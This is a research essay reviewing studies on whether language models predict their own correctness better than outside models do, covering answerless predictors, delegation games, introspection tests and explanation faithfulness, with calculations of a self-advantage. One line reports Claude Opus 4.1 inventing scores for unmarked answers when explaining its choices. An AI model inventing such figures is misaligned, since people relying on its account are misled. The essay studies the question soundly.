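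An assessor predicts from outside the model, so it needs no self-knowledge. Xiao and colleagues treat their answerless predictors as assessors and also as a more general form of P(IK), which is fair because assessors and P(IK) both estimate P(correct | question). But P(IK) is the model's own estimate, so an assessor can serve as the outside baseline that P(IK) has to beat.

### Answering the question silently

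Xiao and colleagues remove the response so that a predictor gains no advantage from knowing more about the subject, which they say "evens the playing field between models of differing abilities". There is some evidence for this in their results, where Qwen2.5-72B beat Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct by 0.087 in AUROC with the responses visible and by 0.006 without them.

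But a predictor can still work out its own answer internally, without writing it down, and base its prediction on how hard the question was for it. The prediction then depends on the predictor's world knowledge again.

Suppose there are 200 questions, half easy and half hard. The target gets 95 of the easy ones and 45 of the hard ones right, which is 70% overall. An outsider that has seen no answers and knows nothing about this target in particular tries every question silently. It is sure of its answer to 90 of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones. Within each half, whether the outsider is sure is unrelated to whether the target is right. The target will still be right on 82.5% of the questions the outsider is sure of, and on only 51% of the rest. If the outsider predicts "correct" whenever it is sure, its AUROC is 0.68.

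More knowledge doesn't always help a predictor that can't see the response. An outsider that confidently knows all 200 answers would judge the target perfectly if it could see the responses. Without them, its AUROC would be 0.5, because it would find every question equally easy. Silent answering works only to the extent that the predictor and the target have trouble with the same questions. Hiding the response therefore weakens the link between a predictor's knowledge and its score, as Xiao and colleagues say, but doesn't remove it.

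Xiao and colleagues' results for two smaller models show that one model can still be the better predictor when neither sees any answers. Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen2.5-7B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.751, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.719 on itself. In predicting Qwen3-8B's correctness, Qwen3-8B scored 0.756 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.714. Qwen3-8B was better on both targets, which shouldn't happen if the two were otherwise equally good at the task. The difference is larger than the noise in the one combination reported twice, Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself, which scored 0.719 in one comparison and 0.730 in another. With only one repeat, this is a rough guide to the noise.

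These figures don't show whether Qwen3-8B was answering silently, was better at reading difficulty from the topic and phrasing of a question, or learned more from the same 10,000 labels. Any of these would give a stronger model an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge.

Kadavath and colleagues have more direct evidence that a prediction made without seeing an answer can depend on whether an answer is available. Their largest model gave an 18% probability that it knew the answer, or P(IK), for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, even though the model had been trained to predict P(IK) only on questions without articles. Across TriviaQA, articles raised P(IK) on average, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer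 is easier to find in them.

They saw a similar pattern with GSM8K. Revealing more of a worked solution generally raised P(IK). Flawed solutions raised it less than correct ones, and solutions to a different problem lowered it. The model was evidently responding, at least in part, to whether the preceding text led to an answer. This is sensible, but an outside model could do the same, since anyone who reads the article can see that the answer is Idaho and that the target model will probably find it.

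A predictor must be limited in what it can work out this way. Xiao and colleagues' predictors output a single token, while some of their targets wrote more than 1,000 tokens of working. A predictor can probably recall a fact before it outputs that token, but it can't carry out a long calculation. I expect silent answering to matter more for trivia than for difficult mathematics, where the predictor would have to judge by how hard the problem looks.

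### Choosing whether to answer or delegate

Two reports describe the same line of experiments on whether recent models can act on what they know before they answer. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* gives interim results for 11 models. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) extends the work with more models and more controls.

Each model first takes a baseline test, which records the questions it gets right. It then plays the Delegate Game. The prompt contains 50 other questions with the model's own earlier answers, unmarked, and marks for an invented teammate. For each new question, the model can answer or hand the question to the teammate, and the goal is to maximize the team's score. A model that can predict which questions it will get right should answer those it got right at baseline and delegate the others. This is a form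 of answerless prediction without any training. When explaining its choices, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes made up scores for its unmarked answers, once giving 11 out of 50 and at other times 32.

The experiments began with GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions that call for reasoning, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. In the interim report, eight of the 11 models improved significantly on their baseline accuracy when they played with GPQA, but only two did with SimpleQA. This was surprising, since people can often tell at a glance whether they know a fact, but find it harder to tell whether they can solve a problem.

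The two sets differ in format as well as in the kind of knowledge they test, so the experiments swapped the formats. GPSA had the GPQA questions without the options, and SimpleMC had factual questions with plausible wrong options written by Claude Opus 4. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when the questions came with options, while removing the options from the science questions made the models do substantially worse.

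At first sight, this looks like silent answering. When the options are visible, the prompt contains the right answer and the model only has to recognise it. This also applies to answerless prediction on MMLU, where the predictor sees all four options but not which one the target chose.

The interim report offers a different explanation, that the improvement in accuracy depends on more than the model's self-knowledge. Some models delegated far too often or too rarely. Some changed their answers between the baseline test and the game, which lowers accuracy more on short-answer questions, where a guess is almost never right. A better measure is the correlation between a model's decision to answer and its correctness at baseline. On this measure, most models did better than chance on all four sets, and the differences between the sets were much smaller. The highest correlation was 0.32, where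 1 would be perfect.

Ackerman found no significant difference between formats (P = 0.08) or between factual and reasoning questions (P = 0.32). The first P value is close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that format could easily have a modest effect. Still, models don't seem to need a list of candidate answers to judge whether they will succeed. If they rely on answering silently, they can do so by either recalling an answer or recognising one.

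#### Is it only the question?

A model could also succeed at the game by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman controlled for question length, the share of non-letter characters, and the features that came with each dataset, such as subject and human-rated difficulty. He also asked models that report token probabilities what percentage of college-educated people would get each question right. After these controls, the correlation with baseline correctness was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four datasets.

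Correctness is a crude proxy for confidence, since a model can be confidently wrong. So Ackerman also measured how widely each model spread its probability over the options at baseline. That spread predicted delegation better than correctness did, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Features of the question often predicted delegation as well or better, but the models didn't always use them well. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more on factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

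When Ackerman asked the models directly how confident they were of getting a question right, their replies were mostly tied more closely to surface signs of difficulty, and less closely to their baseline uncertainty, than their decisions in the game were. This is a reason for caution about untrained answerless prompts, which elicit much the same kind of reply.

Models could also succeed at the game for a mechanical reason. The model outputs either an answer or a token that means "delegate", so probability is split among the possible answers and that token. If no answer is very probable, the delegation token may be the most probable output without the model having assessed its confidence in any sense. Ackerman tested a version in which the model outputs only its decision to answer or delegate, and sees the question again if it chooses to answer. The models he tested still generally did better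 than chance, but the effect was smaller.

This control rules out competition between tokens as the whole explanation. It doesn't rule out silent answering, because a model can settle on an answer internally before it outputs a decision. If it does, we can't tell from the experiment whether the resulting confidence is self-knowledge in the stricter sense, because no second model tried to predict which questions the first would get right. Ackerman's controls for difficulty substitute for that second model, but a model that attempted the question would have more to go on than the question's length, its subject and a guess about how well college graduates would do on it.

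### Anticipating an answer without giving it

Silent answering assumes that a model can settle on an answer without writing it. A second experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests this assumption more directly. The model receives a question from the baseline test again, without its earlier answer. It is told that the earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked for a different one. To do this reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said and then avoid saying it.

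Because any change to a prompt can shift some answers, the models also received a neutral version, in which they were told that their earlier response had been lost and were asked to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong than with the neutral version, but the largest increase was about half of what perfect anticipation would produce.

A model might also change its answer more often by choosing at random, by picking an option it finds implausible, or by making its choices noisier. Random choice doesn't explain the results, because nearly all the models did better than chance on questions they had originally got wrong. Picking implausible options doesn't explain most models' results either. In the interim report's figures for four models, 44% to 73% of the changed answers were the model's second choice at baseline, compared with the 33% expected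 from picking at random among the other three options. Noise is harder to rule out. Of the 12 models Ackerman analyzed this way, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets.

Even this looks less like deliberate anticipation because the models were more likely to change an answer when they had been unsure of it at baseline. If they were predicting their old answer and avoiding it, they should have changed it most often on the questions where it was most predictable. Some weakly held answers may simply have changed under pressure, without the models predicting them first.

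In a more informal example, when Grok 3 delegated a factual question, it sometimes added the answer it would have given. This often matched its baseline answer, especially when that answer had high probability. Grok 3 wrote these remarks after its decision, so they don't show that it had the answer available when it decided. It also failed to change its answers more often on the short-answer sets in the Second Chance Game, so having an answer available and being able to act on it may be separate abilities.

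The evidence for silent answering is suggestive, and clearest for a few OpenAI models. The models Ackerman tested all date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones tended to do better at both games, so silent answering may affect predictions more in current models.

### What each setting removes

The table compares the two settings and the intermediate, letter-only version that Xiao and colleagues used for MMLU.

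| Source of information | Answerful | Chosen letter only | Answerless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer, if the predictor knows it | Can check the response against it | Can check the letter against it | Nothing to check, but silent answering still shows how hard the question is |
| Question difficulty | Left in | Left in | Left in |
| Wording of the response | Left in | Removed | Removed |
| Track record | Left in if the predictor trains on it or receives examples | Same | Same |
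| Self-knowledge, if the target has any | Left in when the target is the predictor | Same | Same, except for signals that arise only while the target answers |

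## Whether a model predicts itself better than another model does

If a model has self-knowledge, it should predict its own successes better than another model can. The comparison is only fair if both models can learn from the same set of the first model's graded answers. A model trained on 10,000 of its own graded answers will probably beat one that has seen none of them, just by learning which topics it gets wrong.

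### Two predictors, one record

Binder and colleagues designed the test that later studies build on. They fine-tune model A on a record of A's behaviour, fine-tune model B on the same record, and ask both how A will behave on new questions. B can learn anything the record contains, so if A still predicts its own behaviour better than B does, A may have access to information that B lacks.

The experimenters asked mostly about small features of a model's output. In one prompt, they asked what the second character of the model's response would be if it were told to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate conversation, they asked it for the next country directly. If it answered "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". The model couldn't succeed by ignoring the hypothetical and continuing the list, since "Togo" would be the wrong reply. Other prompts asked whether its next number would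 be even, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

Binder and colleagues trained models on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested them on six others. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model overall, reached only 31.8% after training on the same data on Llama's behavior. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better than Llama did, with 49.4% accuracy compared with Llama's 36.6%.

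The experimenters checked several other explanations for the models' advantage in predicting themselves. GPT-4o probably didn't need more examples of Llama's behaviour, because its accuracy levelled off after about 10,000, at 35.2% in that analysis. The models probably hadn't memorized facts about themselves beforehand, because they should then have done well before training. The advantage also remained when the experimenters resampled the prompts to keep the outputs about as varied as before training, so it probably didn't come from training making the models' behaviour more predictable.

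Some of the best evidence comes from calibration. If a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a calibrated self-prediction would give "a" as the second character 70% of the time. On this task, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 23.0 for untrained Llama, 21.3 after training on another model's behaviour and 8.7 after training on its own. The training data contained only the most likely output for each prompt, so a predictor couldn't have copied the frequencies from it. Llama's improvement was smaller on other properties.

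In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data contained no hypothetical questions, but GPT-4o's predictions about itself partly shifted to match its new behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

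The advantage has limits. GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than other models did. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, any better than by guessing the most common answer. The training also did not consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user's hint or an "Are you sure?", Llama was 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate.

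Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation, meaning that a model internally computes what it would say and then identifies the second character. That would explain the failures on reviews and stories, because a model can't compute a whole review before outputting its first token.

### From the next word to a correct answer

Binder and colleagues' test needs little change to apply to predictions of correctness. Model A and model B each train on a record of which questions A got right, then predict which new questions A will get right.

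Predicting whether an answer is correct is very different from predicting one of its letters, though. A model that can anticipate its own "Togo" can output "o", but anticipating "James Monroe" doesn't tell it whether Monroe is correct, and if it knew that Jefferson was the third president it would presumably have said so. Binder and colleagues point out this difference and suggest that a model could still use the probabilities it gives to possible answers, so that an answer with an 80% probability becomes "I'm 80% confident I know the answer". Self-knowledge about correctness would then be knowledge of these probabilities, which helps only to the extent that answers with higher probabilities are more often right.

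Earlier work compared models in this way, but less systematically. Binder and colleagues describe the 2022 experiments by Kadavath and colleagues as giving mixed but generally positive results in models of about GPT-3's ability. According to Xiao and colleagues, Shrivastava and colleagues found in 2023 that untuned LLaMA models could sometimes give better confidence estimates for GPT models than the GPT models gave for themselves. This isn't strong evidence against self-knowledge, because a model may have useful information about its own uncertainty but report it badly. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that prompting alone is not enough and that models need fine-tuning on graded answers to produce good estimates. Fine-tuning both predictors on the same grades at least partly addresses both problems.

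### Two large models predict each other

Xiao and colleagues ran this test in both settings on MMLU. Their main pair was Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, which have the same number of layers and the same width, so fine-tuning should affect them in similar ways. In the table, each arrow points from the predictor to the target.

| Predictor → target | Answerless accuracy | Answerless AUROC | Answerful accuracy | Answerful AUROC |
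|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama → Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Qwen → Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Llama → Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude from Qwen's lead with the responses visible that using a stronger predictor matters more than using the model that wrote the answer. With the responses hidden, they find that the two models predict each target about equally well. They argue that a model with private information, such as an internal confidence signal, should have predicted itself better than the other model did.

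The answerless comparison relies mainly on accuracy, but Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama gets 78.3%, so always predicting "correct" would do about as well as any of the four trained predictors. The AUROC scores are more informative and less even. Qwen beat Llama by 0.031 at predicting whether Qwen's answers were correct, but by only 0.006 at predicting whether Llama's were.

### Removing the difference in strength

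Either of those AUROC comparisons would be misleading alone. The target scores higher than the outsider in the first and lower in the second, but both results could arise if Qwen were simply somewhat better at predicting everything.

All four scores together make it possible to separate these effects. Suppose each score is the sum of the predictor's general strength (a or b), how easy the target is to predict (t) and, when a model predicts itself, a bonus (s):

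A→A = a + t_A + s_A

B→A = b + t_A

A→B = a + t_B

B→B = b + t_B + s_B

Adding the two self-predictions and subtracting the two cross-predictions cancels the strengths and the target effects. Half of what remains is the self-advantage:

½ (A→A + B→B − A→B − B→A) = ½ (s_A + s_B)

For the large pair in the answerless setting, this is ½ (0.763 + 0.747 − 0.753 − 0.732), or about +0.013.

Xiao and colleagues ran the same comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B:

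| Predictor → target | Answerless accuracy | Answerless AUROC | Answerful accuracy | Answerful AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | 73.7% | 0.730 | 76.8% | 0.791 |
| Llama → Qwen | 73.1% | 0.737 | 76.1% | 0.790 |
| Qwen → Llama | 69.0% | 0.703 | 75.1% | 0.804 |
| Llama → Llama | 69.4% | 0.728 | 73.0% | 0.775 |

They don't calculate a self-advantage. The values below come from simple arithmetic on their published scores, including those for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B from the previous section.

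| Pair | Setting | Self-advantage in accuracy | Self-advantage in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Answerless | −0.002 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Answerless | +0.005 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Answerless | +0.004 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Answerful | −0.018 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Answerful | −0.007 | −0.014 |

In AUROC, the answerless values are all slightly positive and the answerful values are both slightly negative. We would expect this if models had a little self-knowledge but were at a disadvantage when judging their own visible answers, since they tend to repeat the beliefs behind their mistakes.

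But the values are too small to establish either effect. Xiao and colleagues publish no confidence intervals. With some 3,500 test questions, the choice of questions alone gives a single AUROC a standard error near 0.01. If the errors in the four AUROCs were independent, the self-advantage would also have a standard error of about 0.01. It is probably somewhat smaller, because both predictors of a target face the same questions, and a set that happens to raise one score tends to raise the other. Training also adds noise. Qwen2.5-7B's two scores on itself differ by 0.011, which is almost as large as the biggest self-advantage in the table.

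The three positive answerless values aren't independent evidence either, because Qwen2.5-7B is in two of the pairs and all the targets answered the same questions. The results are compatible with no self-advantage, and also with one of 0.02 or 0.03, which would matter little in practice but would still count as self-knowledge. Even a value of exactly zero wouldn't rule out self-knowledge, because models that fail on the same questions can each use their own uncertainty to predict whether the other is correct.

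The formula also averages over the two models, so a bonus of +0.04 for one and a penalty of −0.04 for the other would give zero.

### More models and unequal ones

With more than two models, the self-advantage is the average self-prediction score minus the average cross-prediction score. The subtraction cancels predictor strength and target difficulty in the same way, as long as every model predicts every other model.

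Xiao and colleagues added Gemma3-27B to the large pair. In the answerless setting, Gemma was the best of the three at predicting its own correctness, with 79.1% accuracy against 78.4% for each of the others, and the worst at predicting both Qwen's and Llama's. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the margins are under one percentage point and a single accuracy score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. For the three models together, the self-advantage in accuracy is +0.3 points without the responses and about −1 point with them.

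Results for four smaller models were just as inconsistent in the answerless setting. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B each predicted their own correctness better than the other three models did. Qwen2.5-7B ranked third of the four at predicting its own correctness, and Llama3.1-8B ranked last at predicting its own. The overall self-advantage was again +0.3 points.

The most striking differences come from three sizes of Gemma3 judging visible responses:

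| Target | Gemma3-4B as predictor | Gemma3-12B as predictor | Gemma3-27B as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 68.7% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | 77.2% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 79.4% | 81.2% | 82.5% |

For every target, larger predictors did better. Gemma3-27B was more than 14 points better than Gemma3-4B at judging Gemma3-4B's own answers.

These scores give a self-advantage of about −4 points, but that shouldn't be taken as a measure of how badly models judge themselves. The calculation assumes that a predictor's strength helps equally on every target, which is clearly false here. Gemma3-27B gets 78.8% of MMLU right, so a predictor that calls all its answers correct scores 78.8%, leaving few mistakes for a stronger predictor to catch. The small model makes more mistakes, so a predictor's strength helps more there. A weak model judging itself is therefore compared with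 stronger models on the target where their strength helps most. The self-advantage is easiest to interpret when the models are about equally strong, as in the pairs above.

### Predictors without training

Fine-tuning might hide self-knowledge, because a model that learns from 10,000 graded examples could come to rely on patterns in the questions and ignore a weaker signal about its own state. Xiao and colleagues address this by having five models that were not fine-tuned for the task predict their own and one another's correctness. The table gives AUROC scores, with self-predictions in bold. The scores reach 0.844, higher than any fine-tuned predictor scored without seeing the answers, so the models here almost certainly saw the responses they were judging.

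| Target | Mistral-7B as predictor | Qwen2.5-7B as predictor | Llama3.1-8B as predictor | Qwen3-8B as predictor | Gemma3-4B as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | **0.633** | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | **0.695** | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.693 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.532 | 0.679 | **0.717** | 0.819 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.710 | 0.716 | **0.794** | 0.633 |
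| Gemma3-4B | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.822 | **0.587** |

Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of every target, which fits Xiao and colleagues' view that the strongest models tend to be the best predictors. But Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B each did worse at predicting whether their own answers were correct than whether any other model's were.

Mistral-7B seems to be the exception. It was barely better than guessing on the other models but scored 0.633 on itself. But every other predictor also got its highest score on Mistral, so Mistral's answers were evidently easy to judge, which explains some of the increase, though perhaps not all of it. Mistral's self-advantage is nearly +0.04 when paired with Llama3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B, but about −0.02 when paired with Gemma3-4B. Over the whole grid the self-advantage is −0.009, and individual pairs range from −0.07 to +0.04. These differences are too large for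 the sample of questions to explain, so they probably reflect particular combinations of predictor and target that a simple sum of predictor strength, target ease and self-prediction bonus doesn't capture.

The largest positive value for a pair of similar models comes from a separate test of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B without training. Qwen scored 0.565 on itself and 0.520 on Llama, and Llama scored 0.668 on itself and 0.656 on Qwen, for a self-advantage of +0.029. The models probably weren't shown the responses, since the scores are so low. If so, this is the study's most favourable result for self-knowledge, at about three times the rough standard error. But it is one pair among many comparisons, and the value fell to +0.009 when the same two models were trained. The first value may have been due to chance, or training may have given each model information it had lacked when predicting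 the other. Repeating the test with more untrained models, without showing them the responses, would help determine which explanation is right.

### Why the two sets of results can both be right

Binder and colleagues' scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B show a self-advantage of nearly 15 percentage points, far larger than any in Xiao and colleagues' results. The two studies are compatible, because self-simulation would do much less to help a model predict whether its MMLU answers are correct.

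One reason is that the predictor has to evaluate an answer as well as predict it. Another is the length of the answer. Binder and colleagues found that self-prediction failed when the output was long, and Xiao and colleagues' target models usually wrote whole paragraphs. A model that can predict a one-word answer such as "Togo" may be unable to predict the result of a page of working. Questions with one- or two-word answers are therefore probably the best place to look for a self-advantage in predicting correctness.

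Models also tend to resemble each other more in which questions they get right than in the second character of an arbitrary continuation. Another model can often tell that a question is hard, but it can't use knowledge of the world to work out which country a model will name after Fiji, because no country is the correct one to come next.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Two studies from 2026 apply similar comparisons to other behaviour and reach opposite conclusions. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026), models predict whether an edit to a prompt would change something they did.

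For example, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the wrong range for the function's output. When the experimenters renamed the two parameters a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A model can then judge, with "yes" or "no", the claim that renaming the parameters would change its description of the range. Karvonen and colleagues count such a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. They discard the cases in between.

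Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. On claims about either model, the other model did as well as the model itself, so there was no evidence that either had privileged access to itself. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, each trained on claims about itself, scored within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and had only read the conversation.

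Self-simulation is hard to use on this task because the model would have to anticipate many full responses to the edited prompt and compare them with the responses to the original. Another model can read the whole conversation and reason that names like "max" and "min" might suggest a range. Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier results are mixed on a simpler version of the task, where the edit removes a planted hint. Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage on that version, but Li and colleagues (2026) found one.

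### Explaining an answer to someone else

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) reports a positive result from a less direct test. A model answers a question and explains its answer, and a second model uses the explanation to predict the first model's answer to a similar question. The questions come from seven datasets, most of them tables of facts about people. In one, the model decides whether a patient has heart disease, and the similar question describes a patient who differs in at most two features, such as age.

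Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of its errors, so the score is 33%. Across 18 models, scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

That doesn't require self-knowledge, since any sensible account of heart disease might help. So Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families tested. The smallest difference was 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 2.6), and the largest was 4.3 points for GPT-5 (3.5 to 5.0). The models' own explanations also did better when the substitute came from a stronger model, so the strength of the explaining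 model probably doesn't account for the difference.

These intervals exclude zero, so the result is statistically much firmer than the small answerless values for correctness, but the effect is modest. Each point is 1% of the possible improvement, and the predictors were wrong roughly 30% of the time without explanations, so a difference of 3 points means about one more correct prediction in a hundred.

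Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of information that no outsider could get from the model's inputs and outputs. Their comparison doesn't quite support that, because the substitute explanation came from a model that had reached the same answer, possibly for different reasons, and had no record of the target's decisions to learn from. An outsider trained on several thousand of those decisions might learn that the target gives a lot of weight to chest pain, and might then explain its decisions just as well.

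A model's explanation can also be informative even if the model doesn't introspect. Mayne and colleagues varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. When it comes first, it helps produce the answer, and if the model reasons similarly about the next patient, the explanation will make its next answer easier to predict. Some of the models also had a reasoning trace that outsiders couldn't see. The Gemma 3 models had no such trace and still showed an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five.

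The two studies may disagree simply because their outsiders had different information. Karvonen and colleagues' outsider trained on the same evidence as the target and matched it, while Mayne and colleagues' outsiders had no such evidence and did slightly worse than the target. Xiao and colleagues' trained predictors are closer to the first case, since each outsider learned from thousands of the target's graded answers. Giving Mayne and colleagues' outsiders a record of the target's decisions before they write their explanations would show how much of the target's remaining advantage depends on access to the model itself.

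## What predictors learn from the question, the answer, its wording and past results

Other models trained on a target model's graded answers predicted its correctness about as well as the target did. Xiao and colleagues studied what such predictors learn by removing parts of the input, retraining the predictor each time and measuring how much worse it performed.

### Removing one input at a time

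The predictor was Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on graded MMLU answers. Its three versions received the question with the full response, the question with only the chosen letter, and the question alone. A predictor with no input can only use the base rate, the share of questions the target gets right, and call every answer correct.

Each removal takes away a different kind of information:

- Cutting the full response down to a letter removes the wording, including any hedges and explanations.
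- Removing the letter leaves the predictor with no claim to check against its world knowledge.
- Removing the question hides how well the target suits this type of question, for example that it does better at history than at algebra.

Xiao and colleagues trained one version of the predictor on a single target's record and another on the records of eight targets: four sizes of Qwen2.5, two Llama models, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-8B itself. The scores below appear to be for Llama3.1-8B as the target, since the full-response row matches that model's results elsewhere in the study. The base rate is Llama's overall accuracy on MMLU.

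| What the predictor receives | Accuracy, one-target predictor | Accuracy, eight-target predictor | AUROC, one-target predictor | AUROC, eight-target predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the base rate | about 66% | about 66% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Question | 70.4% | 72.0% | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 74.5% | 78.9% | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 79.2% | 82.0% | 0.857 | 0.890 |

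For the one-target predictor, the question, the letter and the wording each add between 4 and 5 points of accuracy. The question alone accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement in AUROC. The two measures differ because a predictor can rank questions usefully and still predict that every answer is correct.

Without seeing an answer, the eight-target predictor scores 72.0%, which Xiao and colleagues describe as 22 points above random. Always predicting "correct" would score about 66%, so the question adds only about 6 points over that baseline.

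An outsider made all these predictions, so Llama's private information can't explain any of them directly. It could have affected them indirectly through the wording. If Llama writes "I believe" because some internal signal is weak, the wording makes that signal available to anyone who reads the response.

The wording step also covers more than phrasing. The targets' responses to mathematics questions often included working, so a predictor with the full text could spot an arithmetic slip or a false statement. Spotting these errors takes world knowledge or direct checking of the kind that works on a Sudoku grid. To isolate phrasing, an experimenter could rewrite every response in the same neutral style while keeping the reasoning intact.

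#### An earlier test with swapped answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, separate the question from the answer in a different way. They compare the problem to guessing when a friend, Alice, will make a mistake in one of the many languages she dabbles in. Someone could recognise the language by its sound and look up her error rate in a spreadsheet of her past mistakes, without understanding a word, or could learn the languages and judge what she says.

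To see which method a trained predictor uses, they replaced the target's answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the original labels. The answers then had no useful connection to the labels, so the predictor could learn only which questions the target tended to get wrong. It did about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, but much worse than a predictor fine-tuned on them. Like Xiao and colleagues' results, this suggests that predictors learn a lot from the question and more from checking the answer.

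### Training on eight targets

Adding the letter raised the one-target predictor's accuracy by about 4 points and the eight-target predictor's by about 7. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the skill of using world knowledge to check answers transfers between targets.

A predictor trained on Llama's record might learn to recall the right answer and compare it with the letter Llama chose. The same method works on Gemma's answers, so each new record gives the predictor more practice at one skill. A lesson such as "Llama is weak on contract law" would be much less useful for predicting whether Gemma is correct. If seeing the chosen letter helps more after training on eight records, the extra practice probably made the predictor better at comparing.

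The AUROC scores don't show the same pattern. Adding the letter raises AUROC by 0.075 for the one-target predictor and 0.071 for the eight-target predictor. The eight-target predictor leads by 0.046 with only the question, 0.042 with the letter and 0.033 with the full response. Gains get harder as a score approaches 1, so a similar increase from a higher starting point is slightly more impressive. Still, the evidence that checking answers transfers best comes from accuracy. By AUROC, most of the benefit of the extra records is present before the predictor sees an answer.

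One possible reason is that the eight records cover the same questions. The one-target predictor trains on a single mark per question, which may reflect luck. The eight-target predictor trains on up to eight attempts at each question, so it learns much more about what makes questions hard for language models in general.

The eight-target predictor also gets eight times as many training examples as each one-target predictor, because Xiao and colleagues matched its training compute to the combined total for eight one-target predictors. As a control, they trained both kinds until performance on held-out data stopped improving. The one-target predictor reached 82.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.894, about the same as the eight-target predictor in the main experiment. The eight-target predictor also improved, to 84.5% and 0.912. Short training therefore explains nearly half of the original gap in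 AUROC but much less of the gap in accuracy.

The advantage extends beyond Llama3.1-8B. With full responses, training on eight records improved accuracy for all eight target models on MMLU, raising the average from 80.7% to 82.9%. On TriviaQA, it improved accuracy for every target model except Llama3-70B.

### Hiding the target's name

The prompt normally includes the name of the model that gave the answer. Xiao and colleagues trained a version of the eight-target predictor with this name replaced by a statement that the responses could come from several models. They used the letter-only setting, which suits the test because the style of a full response could reveal which model wrote it.

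| Letter-only predictor | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight targets, with name | 78.9% | 0.852 | 0.034 |
| Eight targets, without name | 76.3% | 0.847 | 0.034 |
| One target | 74.5% | 0.810 | 0.023 |

Without the name of the model that gave the answer, the predictor lost 2.6 points of accuracy but almost nothing in AUROC. It still ranked the answers nearly as well, so the name seems to help mainly with setting the threshold between "correct" and "incorrect". Different base rates may explain some of this, but not all. Llama3.1-8B gets about 66% of MMLU right and Gemma3-27B gets 78.8%, so a predictor without the name should overestimate Llama's accuracy. But that should also have raised the calibration error, which didn't change.

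The predictor that wasn't given the target's name still did better than the one trained only on the target. Most of what the eight-target predictor learned must therefore apply to any model's answers. This result doesn't bear directly on self-knowledge, because a name only identifies which track record to use, and any outsider can have that record.

### Predicting models it has never seen

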